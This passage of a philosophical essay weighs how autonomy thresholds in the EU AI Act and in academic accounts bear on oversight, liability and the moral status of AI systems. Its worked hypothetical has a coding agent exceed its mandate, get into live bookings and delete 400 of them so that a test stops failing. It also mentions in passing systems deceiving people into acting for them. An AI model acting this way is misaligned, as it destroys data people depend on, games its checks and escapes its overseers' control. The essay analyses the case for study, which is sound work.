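Officials often have to decide yes or no. Before a company releases a product, it has to know which duties apply, and an inspector has to be able to check. Speed limits are set at an exact number for similar reasons. Driving does not change in kind at 50 kilometres an hour, but a rule against driving "rather fast" would be hard to obey or enforce.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to machine-based systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The phrase alone sets no minimum, since zero could be one of the levels. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission interpreted it as requiring some reasonable degree of independence from human involvement. A system that produces an output by itself meets this requirement even if a person supplies its input, but one that works only under full manual control does not.

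The Commission has in effect treated autonomy as a matter of degree, with a low minimum that both the chatbot and the coding agent meet. Both also meet a further condition in the definition, that the system must infer from its input how to generate its output. The test for whether the Act applies therefore does not distinguish a system that answers questions from one that works alone overnight.

Other parts of the Act allow for degrees. Human oversight of a high-risk system must be proportionate to its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Act also sets a much sharper threshold for the models themselves, presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is easy to check, but it doesn't measure autonomy or agency.

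Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest how grades of autonomy could guide oversight rules. A system at the second-lowest grade might need only periodic review, while one at the second-highest might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Any such scheme divides a scale at a few cut-offs, so systems that are almost alike will get different treatment if they fall on opposite sides of one.

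Laws of this kind do little to support either side of the philosophical dispute. Legislators can have practical reasons to set a cut-off even if agency comes in degrees, so a legal cut-off is not evidence that agency has a threshold. A duty that increases with autonomy is not evidence that agency comes in degrees either, because a threshold theorist can agree that some agents need more supervision than others.

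Different accounts also use "autonomy" for different properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Waymo car 4 out of 5 because it drives without human control in most circumstances. For Ferreira, a system is autonomous only if nobody holds a revocable authority over what it does on their behalf. By this definition, a car whose passenger sets the destination and can override the trip is not autonomous, however well it drives. A law that combined a threshold from one account with a test from the other would give confused results.

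### Whether one cut-off can serve every purpose

At the symposium, the ethicist Dominic Martin recommended starting with a practical question, such as who is responsible or what has moral status, and only then asking what kind of agency matters. Sebo similarly argued that different forms of agency have different moral implications. Priya's agent shows why this is good advice. Suppose it gets into the live bookings after all and deletes 400 of them because they make one of its tests fail.

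The important facts for oversight are what the agent could access and how long it could work unsupervised. Dung argues that autonomy, efficacy and planning all affect how dangerous an AI system could be, while the relevance of intentionality is unclear. Low efficacy does not guarantee safety, since a system might deceive people into acting for it. Supervision does not guarantee safety either. Facal reports that participants in the symposium worried that people gradually defer to a system that is usually right. A sensible threshold for oversight might be whether the system can do something irreversible, such as deleting bookings that have no backup.

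Liability depends more on what people authorised and what precautions they took. Ferreira calls the record of what a system may do on someone's behalf its mandate. Priya's mandate excluded the live bookings, so the deletion went beyond it, however well the system did the rest of the work. Ferreira makes the person who gave a mandate answerable for the system's behaviour while the mandate is in force, and the owner answerable when there is no mandate. A court might also ask whether the system's developer should have prevented the deletion. None of this requires the system to be an agent. Ferreira counts the setting on a thermostat as a minimal mandate, and a manufacturer can be liable for a kettle that catches fire.

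The agent has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that Priya could wrong it by switching it off. The deleted bookings are irrelevant to this. On the view Dung describes as dominant, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, which none of the five dimensions measures.

Some philosophers think agency could be enough for moral status, even without sentience. Dung points out that the system would need at least minimal goal-directedness, since a system that prefers nothing has no interests to respect. Efficacy would be irrelevant, but long-term plans might give a system an interest in continuing to exist, and the ability to reflect on its interests and endorse them might make those interests matter morally.

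Moral status, legal liability and the need for close oversight don't always occur together. A cat has moral status but can't be held liable for damage it causes. A person with locked-in syndrome has full moral status despite having almost no ability to affect the world, while a program that trades shares by itself may need close oversight although nobody owes it anything. A cut-off that suited the trading program would exclude the patient, and one that included the cat on moral grounds would not help decide who should pay for damage.

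The three questions do not share even a low threshold, such as having a goal. Liability can arise without one, since the kettle has no goal but its maker still has to pay for the fire. The same might be true of moral status. If a creature could feel pain but not pursue anything, those who base moral status on sentience would say that it mattered, although it would not be an agent.
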